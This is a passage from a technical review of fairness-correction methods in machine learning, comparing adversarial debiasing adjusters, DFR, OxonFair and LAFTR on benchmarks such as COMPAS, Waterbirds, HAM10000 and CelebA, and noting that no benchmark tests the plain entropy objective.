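They tested the adjuster on Adult, German credit and COMPAS, with boosted decision trees (XGBoost) as the main model and a logistic regression as the adversary. They report that its trade-off between fairness and accuracy almost exactly matched that of full adversarial debiasing. Because the adjuster still trains against an adversary, it probably has some of the instability of adversarial training, though with far fewer weights to train.

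A company can use the adjuster on a model that it bought and cannot retrain. It can also change λ later by retraining only the adjuster, so it does not have to fix the trade-off before the compute-heavy part of training. Training the adjuster's adversary requires S, and also Y if the goal is equalised odds. The adjuster leaves the features unchanged, so it does not help someone who wants to share Z with a vendor.

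NH-Fair includes two other corrections that need little computation. One is DFR, which freezes the features and retrains only the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, where the background in the training pictures usually matches the type of bird, DFR raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8% and halved the gap. It rarely helped elsewhere, and Tan and colleagues warn that artificial correlations like this one may be easier to fix than differences between groups of people.

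The other, OxonFair, adjusts a finished classifier's decisions to meet a chosen fairness goal. On HAM10000 it cut the parity gap from 17.8 to 0.7 points with no loss of AUC (88.46), while LAFTR had a gap of 9.0 points and an AUC of 86.71. But AUC measures how well the scores rank people, regardless of the final decisions. By the same limit as for MCDP, OxonFair's true-positive rate could be at most about 10 points above its false-positive rate, so its decisions were close to useless. On CelebA its accuracy was 86.49%, but its parity gap was 34.9 points, two points wider than under ordinary training.

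### Which benchmarks test entropy

None of these studies tests the plain entropy objective. LAFTR (the only adversarial method of this kind in NH-Fair), the method that Eberhard and colleagues adjust, and the adversarial methods in Han and colleagues' 2023 benchmark are all forms of loss reversal. Wang and colleagues' earlier comparison included the closely related uniform confusion loss.

MEDFAIR comes closest to testing entropy maximisation against ordinary training, since it includes LNL and ODR, which both have an entropy term. ODR was about level with ordinary training on familiar data and slightly behind it in AUC on new data, while LNL was among the weakest methods on both. Both methods combine entropy with other terms, so these results don't show the effect of entropy alone. Measuring that effect would require adding the plain entropy objective to a benchmark like NH-Fair, tuning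 it separately and trying a wide range of λ.
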